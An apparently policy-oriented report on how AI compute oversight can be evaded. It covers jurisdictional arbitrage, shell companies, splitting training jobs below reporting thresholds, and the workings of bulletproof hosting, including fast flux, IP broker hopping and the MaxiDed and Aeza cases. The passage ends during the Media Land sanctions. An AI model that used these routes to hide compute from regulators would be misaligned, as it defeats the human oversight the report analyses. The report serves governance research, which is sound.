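# Jurisdictional arbitrage and bulletproof hosting as gaps in the oversight of AI compute

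## What compute oversight covers and where it stops

Compute oversight is the attempt to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the machines it runs on. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Training a model keeps many linked chips busy for weeks, while running a finished model, called inference, can need only one server.

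Governments already use compute to regulate AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union places extra duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. But a developer may avoid a government's oversight by moving its work to a country with looser rules, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage. It may also rent machines from a bulletproof host, a hosting company that knowingly serves abusive customers and helps them stay online despite complaints and legal orders. Or it may hide the work altogether.

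### Why regulators look to compute

Much of the literature starts from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which argues that compute matters because more of it has reliably produced more capable systems. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years. The paper also argues that governments can regulate compute. A large training cluster is hard to hide because it draws megawatts of power and fills an industrial building. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few firms make them. Data and algorithms lack most of these features, since anyone who has downloaded a paper or a model can easily copy it.

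AI chip production is still concentrated in a few companies. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that etch their finest features. Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. The main exception is Huawei, which builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of the chips in 2025.

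Measurement is a weaker basis for oversight. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do and that any threshold will need revision as algorithms improve. They add that a data centre may be underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding it does not reveal what its machines are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has built an independent technical means of checking those figures, so in practice oversight works best on firms that would have declared themselves anyway.

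### Five places to attach a rule

A rule can apply to the chip, the data centre, the cloud customer, the developer, or the product sold in a market. That choice determines which company has to comply and what the rule fails to cover.

Export controls apply to the chip. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it updated the restrictions a year later. The seller has to know where the chip is going. Ansari points out that the controls also depend on someone being able to check, after the sale, who is using the chip and whether it has moved to a third country, but they provide no way to do this.

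Reporting rules can apply to data centres. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second and linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Many AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are a natural checkpoint. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies act somewhat as banks do against money laundering. They would run "know your customer" (KYC) checks to establish who is buying and who controls the buyer. They would also keep records, verify some of what customers report and, where the law requires it, cut customers off. A provider can do this without reading customers' code. It can estimate a customer's compute from billing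 data by multiplying together the peak speed of the rented chips, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation rate. However, it cannot see work the same customer has placed with a competitor.

Ansari seems generous in reading the 2023 order as proof that cloud reporting is workable. The customer-identification rules under the order were still a proposal when Heim and colleagues wrote, and the order itself lasted fifteen months.

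Developer duties apply to the company that builds the model, regardless of who owns the machines. The US order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Commission can change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as posing systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 51* text. Providers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to its *General FAQ*.

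Finally, a rule can apply to the product. The AI Act also covers providers in other countries when they intend the output of their systems to be used in the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the recital that gives the reason, which is to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". Even if the EU can enforce this, control over market access gives it leverage only over those who want to sell there, and not over a group that trains a model for its own use.

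### How big is a regulated training run?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is easier to picture as a quantity of hardware. Take a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours
- 6.9 million ÷ (90 days × 24 hours) ≈ 3,200 chips for 90 days

The estimate depends most on the assumed sustained speed. This is the speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, running at about 40% of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The estimate also assumes that the chips work as one linked cluster without interruption, and it leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments. Heim and colleagues estimate more cautiously that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s 90 days. That implies about half the speed assumed here and would raise the estimate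 to 6,000 chips. Google's newer TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so about 1,400 of them would be enough at the same utilisation. A developer could also use half as many chips and train for 180 days.

Epoch AI gives the H100's release price as $34,000, so 3,200 chips cost about $110 million. Most criminals could not afford that, but many companies and nearly all states easily could. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip Nvidia server, so the whole cluster needs only about 4 megawatts before cooling and networking. The large data centres that are easy to spot in satellite images and power permits can draw over 100 megawatts.

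The same arithmetic shows a gap in the American order. A cluster of 3,200 H100s has a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second, 3% of the level at which its owner would have had to report it. Even a training run at the order's own threshold of 10^26 operations would have fit, at this speed, on some 32,000 chips, a third of the reportable size. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the cluster rule would miss some facilities capable of frontier training.

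### Which country's rule applies

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, enforce them, and have its courts judge cases under them. Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, treats these as three separate kinds of authority. A state may hold one without being able to use the others.

States claim the authority to make laws on several grounds, three of which matter most here. According to the Restatement (Fourth), an American summary of foreign relations law excerpted in H2O's open legal casebook *Territorial Principle*, a state has power over persons, property and conduct within its territory, and over conduct that has a substantial effect there. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad.

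Suppose a developer in country A sets up a shell company in country B. The shell rents 3,200 chips in a data centre in country C. The developer then sells access to the finished model to users in country D.

| Country | What it has | Basis of its claim | What it can do on its own soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer and its staff | Nationality; territory, for work done in A | Fine the developer, question its staff |
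| B | The shell company's registration | Nationality | Demand ownership records, strike the company off |
| C | The building and the chips | Territory | Inspect the site, order a shutdown, seize machines |
| D | The users | Effects; territory, for sales made in D | Ban the product, fine a local branch |

All four claims can be valid at once, but only C can send someone to switch off the machines, because A's officials may not act inside C without C's consent. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, stress that a legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give a government control of it. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

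A fifth country may also have jurisdiction. If the company that operates the data centre in C has its headquarters in the United States, the US government can give it orders under the nationality principle. Richardson and colleagues call such a company a "jurisdictional hook". The US has used such hooks before, as in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act after investigators had trouble getting data that American providers stored abroad. A small local operator with no assets outside C gives other countries no such hook.

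### Where the compute is and who owns it

Most of the world's AI compute is within reach of American law. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China (including chips that China makes itself), and less than a fifth is elsewhere.

Ownership of AI compute is just as concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent offshore, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to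 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all China's compute.

The company that owns AI chips is often not the one using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use to train and run models. American cloud companies also commonly build data centres in other countries. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators accounted for 18% of the projects and 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, they measure investment rather than computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects.

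Many governments have no compute on their soil to regulate. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed six leading cloud companies in October 2023 and found data-centre regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Their census left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it predates three years of construction, but a state with no data centres still has to regulate AI through developers or markets.

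Concentration on this scale helps with overseeing the largest developers, but much less with a cluster of 3,200 H100s. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's stock, the cluster is less than 0.02% of it, far too small to show up in national estimates. In September 2026 the public tracker in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The remainder also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

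### Three kinds of escape

The invented developer could get away from country A's rules by lawful relocation, by finding a provider that refuses to comply, or by concealment.

Lawful relocation depends on a gap in the rules. If country A regulates only the clusters on its own territory and country C regulates none, a developer can train in C openly without breaking any law. Heim and colleagues warn that any country acting alone risks pushing customers and cloud companies towards countries with looser rules. They expect some states to court the business, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

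A provider that refuses to comply exploits a lack of enforcement. The rule exists and the authorities know about the breach, but when the operator of the data centre in C ignores an order, C's police and courts take no action against it. Bulletproof hosts sell their services to customers who want a provider that ignores such orders.

Concealment works when regulators or cloud companies lack the information they need to apply the law. C may have a strict law and fully intend to apply it, but its regulator does not know the cluster exists, or the cloud company believes its customer is the shell company in B. The developer might also split the job among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount.

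These problems are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A new law in C would stop the relocation but would not affect a hidden cluster. A satellite might find the hidden cluster, but it would not help against a host whose address everyone already knows. Real cases can also combine these problems, and the shell company in B could appear in any of them. The developer may have registered it openly for tax reasons, or may be using it to deceive a careful provider. Or the provider may know who is behind it and keep the paperwork to show the police.

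## How bulletproof hosting works

Ordinary hosting companies sometimes carry criminal material without knowing it, and most remove it after a complaint. Bulletproof hosts keep it online, and some demand burdensome paperwork before they will consider a takedown request, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies. Customers of bulletproof hosts use the servers to spread malware, run phishing sites and control botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

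The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* describes "bulletproof" as "pure marketing", because these servers are as easy to disrupt as any others. Customers pay for an operator who will not cancel their lease. Researchers know the business from ordinary cybercrime, which runs on cheap general-purpose servers, so their findings do not establish whether these hosts have AI chips.

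### The parts of a host

Any host needs premises, hardware, network addresses, connectivity, a way to find and bill customers, and a company to sign the contracts. It can own these things or rent them. Arnold (2025), in *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, an analysis for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, compares two bulletproof hosts that both kept their machines in the Netherlands:

| Part | Host that owned its parts | Host that rented most of them |
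|---|---|---|
| Premises | Its own data centre, which key staff ran day to day | Space in another company's data centre, with occasional visits |
| Hardware | Almost all its own | Partly its own, with the data centre's technicians doing manual work |
| Network addresses | Direct allocation from the European registry, rarely changed | Leases from several address brokers |
| Connectivity | Several major carriers, plus exchange points reached through decoy internet providers | Resold by the data centre operator, partly through a decoy carrier |
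| Sales | Public websites, easy to trace to the companies behind them | A non-public site and seemingly unrelated brands |
| Company | Long-running British, Dutch and Seychelles companies | A disposable US shell company with anonymous directors |

Most hosts that Spamhaus now tracks resemble the one on the right. Owning a data centre used to be an advantage because it left fewer suppliers who could cut the host off. Arnold thinks it is increasingly a liability, because a building is slow and expensive to leave once the police take an interest in it.

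Computers on the internet find each other by numerical IP addresses. A global body hands out large blocks of these addresses to five regional registries, which pass smaller blocks to internet providers and hosting companies. Those companies can divide their blocks among their customers. A public directory called Whois lists who holds each block, but the provider decides whether the customer's name appears there.

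An autonomous system is a network or group of networks with a single identifying number that other networks use to route traffic. Defenders can block all traffic from an autonomous system, but CISA warns that a host can get a new number from a registry within two to five business days. The host then moves its IP addresses to the new number, and filters set to the old one stop working. Blocking the whole system also cuts off innocent customers if the host is renting space inside a lawful network.

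Leasing has made IP addresses disposable for bulletproof hosts. Most internet abuse still relies on addresses in the older IPv4 format, which are in constant demand, and brokers rent and sell them. When one broker cancels a lease, the host takes addresses from another, which Arnold calls "IP broker hopping". Some brokers also keep poor registry records, so an investigator may not learn that a broker is involved. However, in August 2025 Spamhaus saw a host based in the United States buy address blocks that it had previously rented.

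### Who answers a complaint?

Because the business is divided among several companies, each can refer a complaint to the next. In a typical case described by Arnold, the data centre operator refers the investigator to the customer renting the space, who says that the server belongs to someone else. The server's owner only rents out virtual machines and has no information about its customer except an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider, which connects the server to the rest of the internet, replies that it only carries traffic and that inspecting it would be censorship.

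Some upstream providers that claim ignorance are telling the truth, because they often do not know who their customers' customers are, and the law may not require them to find out. But *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, a study of one German provider by the security firm Recorded Future, criticises upstream companies that step in only when the law compels them. These companies defend the practice as neutrality, but it lets networks with long records of abuse stay online.

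In other cases the same people run several of the companies, so when one receives a legal request, the others find out. Spamhaus knows of requests that leaked to the hosting operation in this way, which gives the host time to alert its customers or destroy evidence. A host can also use shell companies to resist suspension. One host, now defunct, had bought its connectivity through decoy internet providers, and when a data centre was about to suspend it, the host threatened legal action on the grounds that an internet provider is not liable for what its customers do.

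The shell companies are often registered in reputable countries. Spamhaus sees a growing number in Britain and the United States, because a company from a well-known offshore haven is more likely to draw attention in a quick customer check. This is a problem for the KYC proposals for cloud companies, because a check that only confirms a valid company registration would pass many of these customers. Only a check that identified the people in control would have a chance of catching them.

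### Domain names and fast flux

People usually reach a site by its domain name, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into an IP address. In a technique called fast flux, the operator links one domain name to a large pool of addresses and changes which ones DNS returns every few minutes. The addresses belong to front-end machines, usually hijacked computers, which relay traffic to a server whose address is hidden from visitors. If the police seize one of these machines, they get only a relay, and new visitors connect through another.

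*Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory by the US National Security Agency and its partners, calls this arrangement single flux. In double flux, the operator also keeps changing the name servers, the machines that answer DNS queries for the domain. A typical fast-flux domain changes its address every three to five minutes, or 288 to 480 times a day. A blocklist that takes a day to add an address is therefore hundreds of changes behind, although operators reuse addresses and may use only tens of them in a day.

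Some bulletproof hosts sell fast flux as an extra. The NSA quotes one host whose customers could add a "dummy server interface" from their control panel. Complaints and blocklists would then affect only the dummy, not the server behind it.

Defenders can still block the domain name, which stays the same while the addresses change. But fast flux is hard to tell from legitimate traffic, because content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular websites on servers around the world, also rotate addresses to spread the load. Some criminals now put their sites behind one of these lawful networks instead of using hijacked computers. Few organisations can block such a network without losing access to the legitimate sites it serves.

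### Hosts with their own network

The first well-known bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* traces bulletproof hosting to the mid-2000s, when the Russian Business Network became notorious and illicit hosts kept physical servers in countries with weak cybercrime laws. McColo, another early example, used the same model.

This made them fairly easy to find. If a host's whole network consists of 1,000 addresses and 300 of them appear on blacklists of spam or malware sources, its abuse rate is 30%, far above that of any honest company. Several detection systems ranked autonomous systems by this rate. Once a network had a bad enough reputation, other networks could refuse its traffic or stop connecting to it, and some hosts lost all their connections.

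A later system, ASwatch, instead looked for changes in a network's upstream providers. Abusive networks tend to lose these providers after complaints and have to find new ones, and the changes are visible in public routing records. This method does not catch a host that keeps the same providers. CyberBunker, for example, operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany from 2013 until September 2019, when 600 police officers seized it. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) examined the routing records for its three address blocks, about 2,300 addresses, and found that the upstream providers had not changed in more than six years.

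The researchers did find oddities in the traffic. Over six weeks in 2019, they saw CyberBunker's network scan more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses for vulnerable routers. Its web traffic also contained an unusual number of packets of 200 to 300 bytes, which could come from botnet control. However, few organisations can watch traffic from inside a major carrier and a large internet exchange, as these researchers did, and they leave open whether the same signs would reveal any other host.

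### Resellers inside lawful providers

Reputation rankings gave hosts a good reason to stop running their own networks. A host with 300 bad addresses out of 1,000 has an abuse rate of 30% on its own network. If it rents those 1,000 addresses from a lawful provider that has 200,000, the bad ones add only 0.15 percentage points to the provider's abuse rate. Nobody will block the whole provider over that, and the host can move its customers to other addresses when individual ones are blacklisted.

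*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a three-day sample of 30,000 blacklisted addresses, only 50 were in networks with reputations bad enough to count as bulletproof. The rest were inside lawful providers, often in blocks that the provider had passed on to a customer.

Reseller programmes made the move easy. Many providers lease servers in bulk to small companies that rent them out again, and off-the-shelf software handles sign-ups, billing and support. The researchers applied to two such programmes under a false identity and had working servers within days. One provider checked the phone number by text message, and the other required a call that was mostly a sales pitch.

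They ranked smaller blocks of addresses instead. If the provider records in Whois that it has passed those 1,000 addresses to a reseller, an investigator can calculate the rate for that block alone, which is again 30%. Blacklists cover too few addresses for this to work alone, so they also trained a classifier on 14 features of each block, such as how long the customer had held it, how quickly domains came and went, and how much of the block was in use. The classifier flagged 39,000 malicious blocks in 3,200 autonomous systems over about eight months. Fifty providers accounted for more than half of those blocks.

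In cross-validation the classifier found 98% of the known malicious blocks, and 1.5% of its detections were false. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. The researchers also bought servers from bulletproof hosts, which led them to 21 blocks, and the version of the classifier that produced the 39,000 figure recognised only a third of these. This was a hard test, since a block with one bad server is not necessarily malicious as a whole, but it was closer to how a customer would encounter these hosts. The method also relies on providers keeping honest records of their resellers.

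### A marketplace from the inside

Hosts could also operate without the block of addresses. The best evidence comes from MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. The police arrested two men, allegedly the owner and an administrator, and seized servers holding the company's records since January 2011. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) draws on these records, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to measure such hosts from outside. The study checks the records against archived copies of the company's website, its suppliers' prices, and a wiretap that had run for more than two years.

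MaxiDed had no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. It ran a web shop where 14 outside merchants listed servers from lawful hosting companies and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would accept. When a customer bought a server, the merchant got it from the hosting company, usually as an ordinary retail customer. Customers never learned that the merchants existed. MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale, or about $29 on a $146 server, and the merchant paid the hosting company out of the remaining $117 and kept the rest as profit.

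Under this arrangement, the merchants took the risk of dealing with the upstream providers, while MaxiDed found the customers and handled their money. The arrangement also defeated the search for bad address blocks. If 300 abusive addresses were spread over the 394 upstream providers in MaxiDed's supply chain, each provider would have fewer than one on average. The researchers looked up 220 servers at 22 reputable providers and found a recorded sub-allocation for only 24%. None of those records pointed to MaxiDed.

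Over seven years, the merchants and MaxiDed offered 56,113 server packages. Of these, 14,931 explicitly allowed abuse, and only about a fifth of those ever sold. Criminals had plenty of servers to rent, so the limit was demand, which was fairly low. Only 6,782 users ever bought a server, and at most 1,620 servers ran at once.

The oversupply may explain why servers that allowed abuse cost only modestly more. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, a markup of 54%. For virtual servers, which are shares of a physical machine, the prices were $35 and $25, a markup of 40%. The riskiest packages let customers forge the source address on their traffic, a common step in flooding a target. Only these cost much more, at a median of $174, compared with $50 for all packages that did not allow abuse.

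### Who pays for a takedown?

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the upstream provider cut them off, so they bore the risk of a takedown. They managed that risk by renting for shorter periods. The median lease was 91 days for servers that did not allow abuse and 31 days for the riskiest group. Providers shut down about 19% of the servers in the riskiest group early, and the median customer who was cut off lost six days.

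At $174 a month, six days of use are worth about $34. Roughly one lease in five ended early, so the risk of a takedown added only about $6 or $7 to the average cost of a lease. This estimate leaves out the trouble of setting up a new server and combines medians from different sets of servers, but the expense is clearly small, so a customer who keeps a copy of the files can treat each machine as disposable.

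MaxiDed offered little of the protection that the word "bulletproof" implies. It would reinstall a system or move a customer to a new address, sometimes for a fee. When one customer complained that a server had gone down even though the company knew what it was used for, the operator asked for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch it back on. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that "agile abuse enabler" is a better name for this kind of business.

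Blacklists also did little to hinder MaxiDed. Its customers used 906 addresses in 2017, and no abuse feed that the researchers checked flagged more than 40 of them. Some of the unflagged addresses may not have been used for abuse, since a third of paying customers never bought a server that allowed it.

### Where the money went

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in seven years. It paid $1.59 million to the outside merchants and $1.53 million to upstream providers for servers that it sold itself, almost none of which officially allowed abuse. That left $280,618, or about 8% of revenue. The researchers had no figures for wages, offices and equipment, so the true profit must have been lower. Before those expenses, the company made $7,111 in 2016 and lost $306,000 in 2017.

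Noroozian and colleagues conclude that bulletproof hosting is less lucrative than people assume, and that even a slight rise in costs could make it unsustainable. They calculate that a 9% increase in costs over the seven years would have eliminated the surplus.

The paper's own evidence gives a reason to doubt that raising costs would shut down every bulletproof host. MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented servers through MaxiDed, left $399,123 of bills unpaid, and made $4.4 million in profit between 2013 and 2018. Had it paid those bills, MaxiDed's surplus would have been about $680,000. The operators could afford to run MaxiDed at a loss, and did so for more than a year, because it supplied DepFile with servers. Higher costs might close a host that depends on income from renting servers, but they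 would have less effect on one that another crime, or a state, was willing to subsidise.

### The chokepoints

Noroozian and colleagues looked for points where pressure could have stopped the business without a raid, and found few. Supply was concentrated, with 15 of the 394 providers hosting half of all the abuse-allowing servers sold. But if all 15 had refused the merchants' business, the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. MaxiDed's two biggest merchants shared only five of the 15, so no particular provider seems to have been essential.

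The merchants were a better target, because two of the 14 listed 89% of the packages that allowed abuse and made 70% of the sales. But they could not be identified from outside the marketplace, and investigators learned of them only from the seized database. The takedown probably did them little harm, since they could take their servers to another marketplace.

Pressure on a single payment company would have hurt MaxiDed much more in 2012 than in 2018. MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods over the years, but $1.49 million of its revenue came through one service, WebMoney. PayPal became much harder for it to use in 2015, and the operators had dropped PayPal by early 2018. By then Bitcoin had brought in $1.32 million and was about to overtake WebMoney, and MaxiDed had just added eight more cryptocurrencies.

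The remaining options are to raise the host's costs or take down the platform. The researchers admit that takedowns are rare and hard to repeat, but suggest that a believable threat of prosecution would itself raise costs. MaxiDed had advertised openly on the ordinary web, and a company that has to hide finds it harder to attract customers.

All of this evidence comes from one company, MaxiDed, and the records are more than eight years old. MaxiDed was also unusually large, with 2,921 packages that allowed abuse on sale when it closed, while the largest of five rivals the researchers listed had 55. Smaller hosts may depend more heavily on a few suppliers.

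### Adverts on Telegram

More recent evidence on the market comes from adverts on the messaging service Telegram. *A Bulletproof Business?* (Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric, 2026) studied 1,116,071 messages from 167 cybercriminal groups and channels there, sent between January 2023 and March 2025. A classifier marked 207,244 of them as adverts for infrastructure such as hosting, remote access to computers, or systems for sending bulk email. About 38% of these adverts claimed that the service was bulletproof, as did 62% of the adverts for hosting.

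A single community carried 50.3% of the infrastructure adverts, while the median community with any such adverts had 11 adverts. The busiest seller account, however, posted only 3.4% of the adverts, and the largest community alone had 562 sellers. Closing that community would remove a place to advertise, but the sellers would keep their servers and could advertise elsewhere. Half of the ten busiest accounts already posted in more than one community.

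The classifier makes too many mistakes for the exact numbers to matter much. The researchers had only 261 hand-labelled messages to train and test it on, all from 11 communities that specialised in infrastructure. In the samples they checked, 84% of the messages it marked as adverts in those communities were adverts, compared with 78% elsewhere. It missed 5 adverts among 50 messages it had marked as something else. If that rate held for the other 900,000 or so messages, it would have missed about 90,000 adverts, although the researchers caution against extrapolating from the sample this way. Its "bulletproof" label was right 77% of the time.

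Even a perfect count would measure only how often sellers make the claim, not whether their servers stay up when a complaint arrives. Sellers can repeat an advert at almost no cost. Ricaldi and colleagues found that the claim was much more common among the sellers who posted most. This could mean that established hosts make the claim, or that anyone who advertises heavily does.

### A safe country or replaceable parts?

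A bulletproof host can survive because local authorities leave it alone or because it can replace whatever they seize. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes hosts that rely on both. They often place infrastructure in countries that investigate cybercrime weakly or not at all, and they lease servers from providers that may not know who they are dealing with.

Location matters to bulletproof hosts. *Inside the Bulletproof Hosting Business*, by the security firm TrendAI, notes that many adverts name the country where the equipment sits, and that operators seem well informed about how police forces cooperate. According to Arnold, hosts that own their networks remain active where police action is less effective, most notably in Russia, while hosts built from rented parts do well in countries where the police are more of a threat. This suggests that replaceable parts largely substitute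 for a safe country.

The Dutch host that owned its data centre had neither. Because it could not leave, it largely cleared malware, phishing and botnet control from its network after a raid in 2020, and it now appears to allow only pirated films and similar material. CyberBunker is harder to explain, as it lasted six years in Germany with its own addresses and the same upstream providers. Some apparent protection may just be the time police need to build a case.

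MaxiDed had hundreds of alternative suppliers, but losing its platform and two of its people closed the business. Its merchants and any customers with backups could go elsewhere. Having replaceable suppliers protected the customers' work better than it protected the operators, who needed to be in a country where they would not be arrested.

This kind of protection also depends on the servers being easy to replace. In MaxiDed's market, a virtual server for $35 a month had thousands of substitutes. A cluster of 3,200 linked AI chips, the size needed to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days, has very few, and a host that lost one could not rent another from a different retail website. If the authorities wanted such a cluster shut down, the host would depend much more on the country where it was located to keep it running.

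## How bulletproof hosts are disrupted and what survives

Authorities can go after a bulletproof host's machines, people, money or connections, and each approach needs cooperation from different parties. Police can seize servers only where a court will authorise it. A government can sanction a company anywhere in the world, but must rely on banks and suppliers to stop dealing with it.

| Tool | Who has to act | What it can leave in place |
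|---|---|---|
| Server seizure | Police and courts in every country with machines | The operators, and copies of the data elsewhere |
| Domain seizure | A court, and the company that controls the domain name | The servers and everything on them |
| Arrest | Police where the suspect is | The servers, other staff and resellers |
| Indictment | Prosecutors, then any country the suspect visits | The whole business, while the suspect stays at home |
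| Sanctions | The government, then banks and suppliers | The machines, and any company not on the list |
| Disconnection | Every upstream provider | The machines, which can connect through someone else |
| Address withdrawal | The regional registry, or the broker leasing the addresses | The machines, which can take other addresses |
| Network blocking | Each network that wants protection | The host's traffic with every other network |

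Only server seizures remove computing power. The other tools make a host harder to reach, pay or run, but its machines keep working.

### Sanctions on Aeza

Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, rented servers to ransomware gangs, operators of password-stealing programs and a Russian drug marketplace, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. On 1 July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned the company, two subsidiaries, four of its leaders and a British branch that leased IP addresses to criminals.

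American sanctions freeze any property that the listed parties have in the United States or in American hands, and generally forbid Americans to deal with them. They also apply automatically to any company in which listed people together own at least half. Aeza's three owners held a third each, so the sanctions would have covered a new company with the same owners from its first day. They would not have covered a company registered to somebody else until the Treasury found it and added it to the list.

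The replacement took less than three weeks. The security firm Silent Push found that a new network number, allocated on 10 July, belonged to a British company called Hypercore. On 20 July, IP addresses from one of Aeza's two networks began moving to the new network, which soon held more than 2,100 addresses. Silent Push could not tell whether Aeza had changed its name or handed the business to an ally.

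The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November after deciding that it was a front for Aeza. By then, Hypercore had been carrying Aeza's IP addresses for four months. The Treasury also sanctioned a Serbian company, an Uzbek company, Aeza's new director, and a man accused of setting up front companies and payment channels, according to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*. The UK government added Aeza Group to its Russia sanctions list the same day.

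Before the first sanctions, Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's three owners over the drug marketplace, and the third was running the company in their absence.

Aeza was still attracting botnet operators a year after the Treasury first sanctioned it in July 2025. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 214 newly detected botnet controllers, the servers that run botnets, on Aeza's network in the second half of 2025 and 204 in the first half of 2026. Both periods came after the sanctions, so the figures cannot show how much business Aeza lost when they were imposed.

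### Seizing the servers

Dutch police have been able to seize hardware because many criminal services run on machines in the Netherlands, which has some of Europe's largest internet exchanges. In February 2025, Amsterdam police seized 127 servers from a host called XHost after two years of preparation, according to Techzine's *Dutch police capture 127 bulletproof cybercrime servers* (2025).

A larger seizure followed on 12 November, when police removed about 250 servers from data centres in The Hague and Zoetermeer, taking thousands of virtual servers offline. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* reported that the host had been active since 2022 and had come up in more than 80 investigations. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the company served only to facilitate crime, so police apparently had no lawful customers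 to consider, as they would when emptying a mixed data centre.

All 250 machines were in one country. By contrast, Eurojust's *Servers used cybercrime around world taken down* describes a March 2026 operation against 24 servers in seven countries. The servers belonged to a criminal proxy service, which hides where its customers' traffic comes from. Authorities from France, Austria, the Netherlands and the United States met several times to plan the operation, and Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, passed requests to four more countries. A host that spreads its servers this way creates a lot of work for investigators, and part of the service can keep running if one country refuses to help.

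The delay gives operators time to prepare. Cian Heasley, a security consultant quoted in The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*, says hosts have often copied their infrastructure elsewhere by the time investigators have a warrant. The Dutch police had made no arrests when they announced the November seizure, so the operators were free to start again if they had money and backups.

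Customers lose more when police seize servers than when a provider cancels their lease. Police keep the disks, so customers lose any files they haven't copied elsewhere and have to worry about what police may find. The Dutch police planned to search the servers seized in November for clues to operators and users. Their stated first aim, however, was to stop the crimes, according to Privacy-Web's *Duizenden servers in beslaggenomen in omvangrijk cybercrime onderzoek*.

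### Media Land and its missing operator

A week after that seizure, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another host in St Petersburg. Its director, Alexander Volosovik, advertised on criminal forums as "Yalishanda", and its customers included the LockBit ransomware group. Britain's National Crime Agency expected the sanctions to make it harder for customers to plan, launch and profit from their crimes.

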